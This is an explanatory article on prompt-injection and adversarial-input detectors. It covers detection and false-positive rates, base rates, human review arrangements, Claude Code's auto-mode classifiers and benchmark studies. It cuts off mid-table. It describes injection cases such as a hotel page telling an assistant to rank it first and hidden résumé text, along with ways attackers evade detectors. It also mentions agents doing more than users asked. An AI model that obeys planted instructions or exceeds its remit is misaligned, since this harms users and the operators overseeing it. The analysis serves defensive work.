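# Detecting adversarial inputs as a security control: how high a detection rate is enough when a person reviews the alarms

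## What is a detector of adversarial inputs, and where does a person come in?

An adversarial input is an image, prompt or document designed to make an AI system err or misbehave. A detector of adversarial inputs is a separate program, usually a machine-learning classifier, that examines the system's inputs, or what the system is about to do, and flags anything that resembles an attack. Some operators let the detector act on its flags automatically, while others have a person review them first.

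Suppose a detector flags 60% of attacks and a person checks every flag before anything happens. Whether this counts as a security control, as a lock or a password does, also depends on what the missed 40% can do, how many harmless inputs the detector flags, how well the reviewer tells them from attacks, and whether an attacker can deliberately evade the detector.

### Who the attacker is

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. One example in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a stop sign that a vision system classifies as a speed-limit sign. The attacker here is anyone who can alter what the camera records.

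A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer forbids. For example, if a developer sets up a homework tutor to give only hints, a pupil who words a request to get the finished answer is both an attacker and a customer.

In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker places instructions in content that a model reads on a user's behalf. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page contains an instruction for AI systems to rank that hotel first. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, with the model in place of the person the email is meant to fool. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and call the third-party kind "indirect".

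### From a score to a flag

A detector scores each item by how much it resembles an attack. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags any item whose score passes it. What to do with a flagged item is a separate decision, and the usual choices are to block it, attach a warning or send it to a reviewer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a model that runs commands and edits files for its user. Its auto mode uses two detectors, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first scans the web pages, files and other material that the agent fetches. If something looks like a prompt injection, the detector adds a warning to the text the model reads and lets the material through. The second checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Human review suits cases with scores in the middle of a detector's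 range, where the detector is unsure. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, point out that a detector can pass such low-confidence cases to a more expensive model or to a person.

Making the model itself harder to mislead is a separate defence, and researchers tried it first. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes how researchers first tried to build image classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly, mostly failed, and then turned to detecting and rejecting them. For language models, the equivalent of correct labelling is training the model to follow its most trusted instructions and disregard the rest, which is the purpose of the dataset in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026).

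Published figures often mix the two defences, so a very low attack success rate may be due much more to the model than to the detector. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against Anthropic's latest models with no added safeguards, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average; with auto mode on, none did. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automatic review mode was on. The added check therefore stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would have worked against the OpenAI model, while almost none worked against the Anthropic models even without a check. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its review mode, so the ranking of the two companies deserves some caution, but the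 distinction between the model's resistance and the detector's effect still holds.

### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error, and describing both takes four counts. The example below uses invented numbers for 10,000 items, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
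| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 items, 100 of which are attacks, and flags 60 of the attacks and 99 of the harmless items. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, 60%, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't, 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all screened items that are attacks, also 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are attacks, 60 of 159, or about 38%. Most of the alarms a reviewer checks are therefore false, and the share of false alarms rises quickly as attacks become rarer.

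Detection rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the 60 caught attacks in the numerator. The detection rate divides them by all attacks, a total the operator of a live system rarely knows because nobody has a list of the attacks the detector missed. Precision divides them by all alarms, which a reviewer can count.

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector sorts correctly. Product descriptions tend to quote it, but it is the least useful figure here. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 98.6% (9,861 of 10,000 items), while a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

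A test set that is mostly attacks creates the opposite distortion. Akinrele and Gowda trained a detector based on RoBERTa, a mid-sized language model, and tested it on held-out prompts from the same public collections as its training data. Its accuracy was 96.4%, but 109 of the 149 test prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 73%.

### Moving the threshold

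The 60% and the 1% in the table belong together. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector flags more attacks and more harmless items; if the operator raises it, both numbers fall. Each threshold gives one pair of detection rate and false-positive rate, called an operating point, and all the pairs together trace a curve. Engineers call it the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. These are three points on the curve of the RoBERTa detector, as Akinrele and Gowda measured them, averaged over three training runs:

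| False-positive rate | Detection rate, familiar data | Detection rate, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 44% |
| 5% | 96% | 58% |
| 10% | 98% | 63% |

The familiar data are the held-out prompts just described. The unfamiliar data consist of harmful prompts and everyday instructions, both from collections that the researchers had kept out of training. On familiar data, the same detector looks excellent if an operator can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless traffic, but misses nearly half of the attacks if the operator can tolerate only 1%. The 1% entry for familiar data is rough, because each test split held only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm amounts to 2.5%.

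On unfamiliar data the curve is lower and much flatter. Raising the false positive rate from 5% to 10% doubles the number of false alarms the reviewer has to check and raises the detection rate by five percentage points. The detector catches about 60% of adversarial inputs in this data, the figure in the opening question, at the settings that allow more false positives.

An operator can change the threshold freely, but this only moves the detector along its existing curve, and some curves contain no useful point. Carlini and Wagner re-created two closely related detectors that had flagged about 98% of adversarial examples on images of handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, the detectors had to flag 40% of the harmless images to catch 70% of the attacks, even though those attacks were not designed to evade a detector.

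### Three places for a person

The same detector can give very different protection depending on where the person stands. Three arrangements cover most systems in use:

- A: the detector flags, and a person decides what to do with each flagged item.
- B: a person reviews every action, whether or not a detector is present.
- C: the detector blocks by itself, and a person comes in only after an appeal or after repeated blocks.

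The next table applies each to the 10,000 items above, treating every item as one action. It compares a perfect reviewer with one who approves everything.

| Arrangement | Items the person sees | Attacks that fail, perfect reviewer | Attacks that fail, reviewer approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 159 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| C | Appeals and repeated blocks | 60 | 60, less any released on appeal |

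In arrangement A, the reviewer can correct false alarms by releasing the 99 harmless items that the detector flagged. The reviewer can't correct misses, because the 40 attacks that scored below the threshold went through without review. The share of attacks stopped therefore can't exceed the detection rate, however skilled the reviewer is. It falls below that rate if the reviewer releases a real attack by mistake.

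Arrangement B has no such ceiling, because the person sees every action. Claude Code originally worked this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes default permissions under which the agent asks for approval of every file write and shell command. The drawback is the number of requests, 93% of which users accepted, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does mean that the rare dangerous request arrives in a long run of approvals.

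In arrangement C, a flagged item stays blocked unless someone intervenes, so an inattentive reviewer does far less damage than in A, and the burden of false alarms falls on whoever was blocked. Auto mode follows this pattern, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. As in A, nobody reviews an attack that the classifier misses. Repeated blocks are also an unreliable way to alert the user. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of being blocked, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of the first three got through before the user was alerted.

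Who reviews an alarm matters as much as when they are called in. In Claude Code the reviewer is the user, which makes sense against prompt injection because the user is the victim. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and would be approving their own attack, so the reviewer has to work for the operator. In arrangement C, some of the appeals that reach this reviewer will come from attackers.

### How to judge a security control

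Engineers judge most classifiers by average performance. If a program that sorts photographs gets 60% of the difficult ones right, it will keep getting about 60% right as long as similar photographs arrive. But attackers look for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, so an average measured on one mixture of attacks may not hold when they choose a different mixture.

Suppose two detectors each have a detection rate of 60% on the same benchmark. The first misses a random 40% of all attempts. The second misses every attack of one kind, which makes up 40% of the test set, and catches all the others. An attacker who discovers this gap can use only that kind of attack, and the second detector will catch none of the attempts.

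Real detectors have gaps of this sort. Akinrele and Gowda also tested a version of the RoBERTa detector with added hand-written rules about the structure of prompts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it flagged 96% of attacks in the familiar data, 59% in the unfamiliar set of harmful prompts and 31% in a separate benchmark of prompt injections. An attacker can choose to use prompt injections, so the 31% matters more than the higher average across the three.

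It is harder to say how much the attacker knows. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept the old rule that a defence should not depend on secrecy, and grant that an attacker may well know everything about the classifier. They find it less plausible that the attacker will also know every detail of a separate detector. Carlini and Wagner avoid guessing by testing each detector against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know it exists, one who knows its design, and one who also knows all its parameters. A detection rate is incomplete without a description of what the attacker knew.

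The weakest point may be outside the detector. According to OpenAI, an attack on an agent needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party). A detector of adversarial inputs checks the source, while a person who approves each outgoing message controls the sink and can stop an attack even if the planted text went undetected.

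There is a reasonable case for a more lenient standard. Anthropic argues that its classifier is worth having even if it is imperfect, because many users would otherwise run the agent with no checks. This seems right for much of what auto mode is meant to catch. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch an agent's honest mistakes and its tendency to do more than the user asked. These errors aren't designed to evade the classifier, so its average miss rate is a fair measure of the risk they pose. That rate is a poor measure of the risk from someone who writes a web page in the hope that an agent will read it, because that person can revise the page and try again.

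## How many alarms are true when attacks are rare?

In the example of 10,000 items, 1% of the items were attacks and 38% of the alarms were true. Attacks are far rarer in many systems, so an equally good detector has lower precision there.

### The formula for precision

Suppose a detector screens N items. A share π of them are attacks, and the detector flags a share d of those, which gives πdN true alarms. The other (1 − π)N items are harmless, and the detector flags a share f of those, which gives (1 − π)fN false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

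precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. Dividing true alarms by false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

true alarms ÷ false alarms = π/(1 − π) × d/f

The first factor depends only on the traffic and the second only on the detector. If attacks become ten times rarer, d/f must be about ten times larger to keep the same precision. The detection rate can't rise above 100%, so nearly all of that increase has to come from a lower false-positive rate.

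In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated how the share of true alarms changes as attacks become rarer, using a prompt-injection detector that had scored close to perfectly on held-out test data. If one prompt in ten is an attack, 89% of the detector's alarms are true. The share falls to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

### Axelsson's million audit records

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. An intrusion detection system is a program that searches a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated how many of such a system's alarms would be true at a small site with a couple of dozen users.

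He assumed that the site logs a million audit records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. He took the ten from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave. He had no good data for the two a day and said only that the number did not seem unreasonable. Intrusions therefore affect 20 records in a million, so π is 2 in 100,000.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
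|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

Harmless records outnumber intrusive ones by about 50,000 to one, so the formula multiplies f by 0.99998 and d by 0.00002. A detector that catches a tenth of intrusions at the lower false-positive rate has about eight times the precision of one that catches them all at the higher rate. It also misses nine intrusions in ten, which precision doesn't measure.

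Axelsson counted ten records as one event, which gives the site 100,000 events a day. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. One person might manage to investigate them all, but Axelsson thought the officer would stop trying, because people learn to ignore a device that raises so many false alarms. The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), sets the most an officer could tolerate at 50% false alarms, though he suspected that most operators would already have lost faith at that rate. His evidence came from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, since nobody had tested this in computer security.

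The journal version also compares the false-positive rate the site would need with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close.

When the detector raises no alarm, the probability that the event is harmless is above 99.99%, but this is true of any detector at this site, including one that never raises an alarm. A long period without alarms therefore provides almost no information about the detection rate.

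### A million tool outputs a day

An AI agent that checks everything it reads is in much the same position. In an invented example, an operator's agents receive a million tool outputs a day, such as web pages, emails and search results, and ten of them contain an attack. The detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

The detector raises nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so its precision is 0.09%. At two minutes per alarm, review takes about 334 hours a day, or 37 hours for every attack found. That workload requires 42 people working eight hours each.

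An operator might still be willing to pay for this review. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that acceptable precision depends on the cost of an intervention, such as a phone call to confirm a large transfer, and the harm it prevents. If one successful attack costs a bank far more than 37 hours of wages, the review is worth its cost, provided that the reviewers stay alert through about 1,100 false alarms for every real one.

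If the false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000 and everything else stays the same, the nine true alarms come with ten false ones. Precision is then about 47%, and one person can review the day's alarms in 38 minutes. If the detection rate then dropped from 90% to 60%, precision would fall only to about 38%, but four attacks a day would get past the detector instead of one, which is more serious.

### How low does the false-positive rate have to be?

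An operator who wants a particular precision p can rearrange the formula to find the largest false-positive rate that allows it:

f = πd(1 − p) / ((1 − π)p)

These are the limits for the invented example, with ten attacks in a million outputs and a detection rate of 90%.

| Wanted precision | Largest false-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 50% | 9 in a million | 9 |
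| 10% | 81 in a million | 81 |
| 1% | 891 in a million | 891 |

Staffing sets a separate limit. If reviewers can handle C alarms a day out of N screened items, the largest false-positive rate is:

f = (C/N − πd) / (1 − π)

One person who spends two minutes on each alarm can review 240 in eight hours. That allows a false-positive rate of 0.023%, but only about 4% of the alarms would then be true. For half of them to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be roughly 26 times lower. An operator who plans only for staffing can therefore end up with alarms that one person has time to review but, if Axelsson was right, will soon stop taking seriously.

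When attacks are common, the staffing limit can be the stricter one. If 1% of the million outputs were attacks, the detector would raise 9,000 true alarms a day, and reviewing those alone would take 300 hours.

Rates this low are hard to reach and to verify. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, reports how many attacks each one catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a system that screens every tool output sees mostly harmless ones. Even 1% is a thousand times the rate at which 47% of alarms were true in the invented example. Raising the threshold to reach that lower rate would also make a detector miss more attacks, as it did with Akinrele and Gowda's detector. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would have to run it on about 300,000 harmless items without one false alarm.

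### What is known about real base rates

Until recently, anyone doing this calculation for prompt injection had to guess π, as Axelsson did for intrusions. Measurements published in 2026 give fairly good estimates of π for two settings, and the estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that software can read but a person can't see. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The rates in two separate collections were 1.19% and 0.91%.

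Reviewers checked samples of the flags on part of the data, and the results imply that 86% were real, so the confirmed rate is closer to 0.9%. The researchers call their estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some cases. They also checked 100 of the résumés that both this detector and a second one had passed, and found no hidden text. Even so, up to 3% of these résumés could contain hidden text, so the true rate could be several times higher.

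The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. It is about 1% if the employer wants to catch every form of cheating. But more than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, and no instructions to an AI system. Counting only prompt injections leaves about 140 résumés, a base rate of about 0.07%.

On the open web, injections are much rarer. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After review, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

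This figure is too low in one respect, because a phrase search misses injections that use other words. But it also counts many confirmed instructions that try to protect a site's content or identify bots rather than harm anyone, which inflates it.

The search matched 20,350 pages, and slightly under half of them contained a real injection. The false matches therefore came to about 9 per million pages searched, roughly the false-positive rate that Axelsson asked for. A fixed list of phrases can achieve such a low rate because harmless pages seldom contain those phrases, but nobody knows what share of all injections the list caught.

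In a study published in April 2026, Google also searched monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each. A phrase search returned mostly articles and research papers about prompt injection. Google then had Gemini classify the matches, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts at search promotion, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the base rate can't be calculated from the study.

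An operator can't learn from either setting how often its own agents meet an attack. Each page counts once in an archive, but agents visit some pages constantly and most never. Attackers also have reason to put injections on the pages that agents visit.

The closest evidence from live use comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which drew on pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. The agent's classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of these pages, and the researchers added others that matched suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 candidates. Three language models voted twice on each candidate, and the researchers counted a page as an injection if it got at least four of the six votes. 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, met that threshold.

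This 5.3% is a share of suspicious pages, not a base rate. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, only about one in ten of its flags would have been true. All the votes came from models, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The next table applies the formula to these settings, with a detection rate of 90% throughout.

| Setting | Base rate | Precision at f = 1% | Precision at f = 0.1% | Precision at f = 1 in 100,000 |
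|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of it attacks | 50% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Résumés, any hidden text | 1% | 48% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Résumés, hidden instructions only | 0.07% | 6% | 39% | 98% |
| Axelsson's site (assumed) | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 64% |
| Public web pages | 8 in a million | 0.07% | 0.7% | 42% |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be quite usable for résumés but nearly useless for pages drawn at random from the web. An operator usually doesn't know which base rate applies. At 8 attacks per million, a random sample of 100,000 pages would on average contain fewer than one attack, so checking a sample that size by hand won't establish the rate. *Evaluating Deception* recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, which seems the only honest way to report it.

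A detector's false-positive rate also depends on what the harmless traffic looks like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector tested with attacks making up 2% of sessions. Its alarms were true 11.7% of the time when the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% of the time when they were chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks. With a mixture of both kinds, it raised about 12 false alarms for every true one.

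### Ways to raise the share of true alarms

The base-rate argument assumes that the detector screens every input and that a person reviews each flag separately. Operators can change both, but each change lets some attacks through or delays the response.

One option is to screen only the outputs that come just before a risky action, such as sending data or making a payment. This raises the base rate by removing harmless outputs. Suppose that in the invented example only one output in a hundred leads to a risky action, but nine of the ten attacks require such an action. The detector then screens 10,000 outputs and raises about eight true alarms and 100 false ones. Its precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, and review time falls from 334 hours to under four.

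The drawback is one more missed attack a day, predictably of the kind that involves no risky action. For example, a hotel page can get an assistant to recommend the hotel without triggering a payment or a file transfer. The gain may also be smaller than the example suggests, because harmless uses of risky actions look more like attacks than harmless reading does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* found that harmless items that resemble attacks cut precision by two thirds.

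Grouping similar alarms saves work when alarms repeat. Khodayari and colleagues had 31,206 matches to check, including some from two other search services. They grouped the matches by phrase, surrounding text and position on the page, so that reviewers could judge a whole group at once. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed cases, and one of them appeared on 1,463 pages across only two hosts. But a mistaken judgment then affects the whole group, and an attacker whose page resembles a group that reviewers have marked harmless gets through.

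Grouping outputs by session helps little if false alarms are independent. If an agent reads 100 outputs in a session and the false-positive rate is 1% per output, 63% of harmless sessions contain at least one false alarm. The million outputs become 10,000 sessions, and reviewers still face about 6,300 alarms, each of which takes longer to check. Sessions and accounts are useful units only if false alarms cluster in a few of them. Axelsson's analysis fixed the unit at ten records, and he listed the choice of unit among its open problems.

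An operator who tracks accounts can also wait until the detector has flagged several items from the same account. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker and that the detector's results on successive items are independent. If the operator acts only when the detector flags both of two items, precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, but the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. Requiring flags on all of three items raises precision to 88% and lowers the detection rate to 73%.

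In practice the verdicts are seldom independent, because whatever makes a detector misjudge one harmless item tends to recur in the next. Shire and Kim's detector gave scores of 0.9 or more, close to certainty, to about a third of a set of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Someone who writes about computer security for a living could get three false flags in one morning.

Waiting also gives the attacker time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best length of time to wait after a signal before acting on it. In its simulations, a simplified version of this rule did better than policies common in practice, including those that act after a fixed number of signals. Such a rule is suited to stopping an intruder who has to stay in a system for a while to do damage. It is little use when an agent can send a confidential file in a single step, unless the operator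 holds the action until the wait is over, which delays every user whose action is flagged.

The remaining option is to have software check the alarms before a person does. If a second program dismissed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the invented example and kept 95% of the true ones, about 109 alarms would reach the reviewers, and 8% of those would be true. The delay can be short. In the résumé study, simple rules about the appearance of text sent only about 2% of files on to a language model, and the average file took 1.35 seconds.

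However, later checks never receive what the first program drops, and a strict second program adds misses of its own. In Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, the main detector alone had a precision of 86% on the 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed. Reviewers sampled 100 of the flags on which the two detectors agreed, and all were real. But an operator who acted only on those flags would have missed about 29% of the hidden text that at least one detector found, compared with about 6% for the main detector alone.

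## How do deployed detectors trade missed attacks against false alarms?

The detector in the invented example caught 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. In October 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On* reported results for fifteen real prompt-injection detectors at that false-positive rate on three benchmarks. Four of them caught at least 90% of the attacks on one benchmark, but none caught at least 40% on all three.

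### Fifteen detectors, three benchmarks

Counting false alarms requires material known to be harmless. Zhuowen Liu, who ran the study, collected it from two simulated environments for AI agents. In AgentDojo, an agent does office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and in τ-bench it serves the customers of a shop and an airline. Both environments include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran these calls with a script, without a language model or any attack in the simulation, so the outputs were harmless by construction. This produced 339 tool outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

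To get outputs with injections, Liu planted attacks from published collections in places where an outsider could write, such as calendar entries or product names, and reran the same calls. Liu counted an output as containing an injection if it differed from its clean version. Liu had first searched each output for the planted text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks of longer texts, so this method labeled every output with one particular attack as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

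The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions, some with instructions inserted into them. It is older and better known, and a 2025 comparison of nine open detectors used it to conclude that one of them, PIGuard, works well.

Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items in a benchmark, because an agent encounters far more harmless outputs than injected ones. The results slightly overstate the detectors' performance because Liu chose the thresholds on the same items used for the test, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance.

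| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default threshold | Detection at f = 1%, AgentDojo | Detection at f = 1%, τ-bench | Detection at f = 1%, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
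| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, the rankings on these two benchmarks were unrelated (the rank correlation was 0.01, where 1 means the same order). Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28, which could be due to chance.

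At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same set. When the threshold was raised enough to bring false alarms down to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the attacks. For the same change, ProtectAI v2's detection rate fell from 58.6% to 0.5%, which is worse than flagging one output in a hundred at random.

Reporting these figures to decimal places overstates their precision. One per cent of the 585 harmless outputs in the AgentDojo test is about six, so a few unusual ones can determine the threshold. Liu also tested Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, as a detector. It caught 55% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-alarm rate, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%.

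False-positive rates carried over much better than detection rates. A detector that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67. An operator can measure false alarms on the agent's own harmless outputs, without needing any attacks. Ordinary text is not an adequate substitute for these outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. PIGuard flagged a harmless output that confirmed a password change.

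### Why a detector works on one benchmark and fails on another

Liu attributes the differences to the format of each detector's training texts. PIGuard's public training data include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's main test were not among them, but those attacks came from the same collection and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

PIGuard's training data contain 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as parts of a tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 texts and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. If it mainly recognised wording, it should have caught the first group more often.

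By contrast, Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with instructions planted in them, the same form as the test material. Liu searched five sources of its training data and found such examples but no attack text from any of the benchmarks.

The explanation is plausible but rests on few cases. Only these two detectors have enough public training data to check, and Liu's search misses paraphrases because it finds only exact copies. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 fits the explanation less well, because its documentation mentions no training on agent data, yet it caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms.

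Detection rates also depend on what the attacker is trying to do. BIPIA groups its attacks by aim, and the hardest group to detect was injections that ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that distort the answer to the user's question, but only 16% of one kind of attack on program code.

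Some false alarms are easy to remove. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and its false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs as tool results rather than "other". Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20% to 6.7% and left its detection rate almost unchanged. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3% of the attacks. An operator should make such changes before paying people to review the alarms, but should not expect them to fix a detector that is poorly suited to the material.

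### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent reads several outputs in the course of one task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop it. If the detector flags each harmless output with probability f, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in n outputs is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

The term (1 − f)^n is the probability that all n outputs pass. In Liu's study, AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 outputs and τ-bench tasks averaged 2.3. The next table compares the formula's prediction with the actual share of harmless tasks in which a detector flagged something.

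| Detector and benchmark | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, by the formula | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, partly because it uses the average task length when tasks differ in length. With f at 30%, a task with one output has a 30% chance of a false alarm and a task with six has an 88% chance. The average of those two chances is 59%, but the formula gives 71% for the tasks' average length of 3.5 outputs.

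The other reason is that false alarms aren't independent. Here, a tool tends to return messages in the same form each time, so several false alarms fall on one task and none on others. The three AgentDojo rows isolate this effect because each detector ran on the same tasks and flagged about 30% of outputs. Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must have clustered in fewer tasks than ProtectAI v2's.

The formula still gives operators a useful cautious estimate, especially for longer tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a task with 50 outputs has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.1%. This limit would apply even if attacks were common enough to make most alarms true.

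The harm from stopping a task depends on what the operator does with a flag. Liu assumed that the system either drops the flagged output or halts and asks a person, and counted the task as lost in both cases. A reviewer who answers quickly could save some of those tasks, though the user would still have to wait.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A detector's false-positive rate is highest among people who write about the things it looks for. Shire and Kim built a test set of 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as security documentation, system prompts and how injections work. They or their team wrote 600, and the other 872 came from public collections. Two people checked a sample of 200 prompts and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

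Shire and Kim's main measure on ordinary test data was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The best detector scored above 0.98 out of 1, but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts from public collections.

Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for three kinds of detector, from a simple word-frequency model to DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model. No threshold met both of their targets, an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the harmless prompts from public collections. At the most favourable settings, the false-positive rates were between 23% and 28%.

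When the researchers added harmless look-alikes to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on the prompts written for the test, but most remained on the public prompts. This agrees with Liu's finding that a detector works best on material in a form that appeared in its training data. Operators who test a fix on examples they wrote themselves may therefore overestimate how well it works.

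Shire and Kim chose these prompts because they are hard and, as they say, we should not expect false alarms on a third of harmless prompts in ordinary traffic. But hard prompts may be a large part of the traffic for a company whose customers are security engineers.

In the same experiment, they trained the DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and each time picked the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 scores on test data were nearly identical. An operator who retrains a detector and keeps the old threshold could therefore end up with a very different balance between missed attacks and false alarms without noticing it from the F1 score.

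F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test set, because precision does. A detector with a 98% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate has an F1 score of 0.98 when half the items are attacks, but only 0.09 when one item in a thousand is an attack.

Akinrele and Gowda, whose study appeared in May 2026, found that the detector with the best F1 score was often not the one that caught most attacks at a low false-positive rate. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for attacks with the F1 score for harmless prompts. These results are averages over three training runs:

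| Benchmark | Detector | Macro-F1 | Detection rate at f = 1% |
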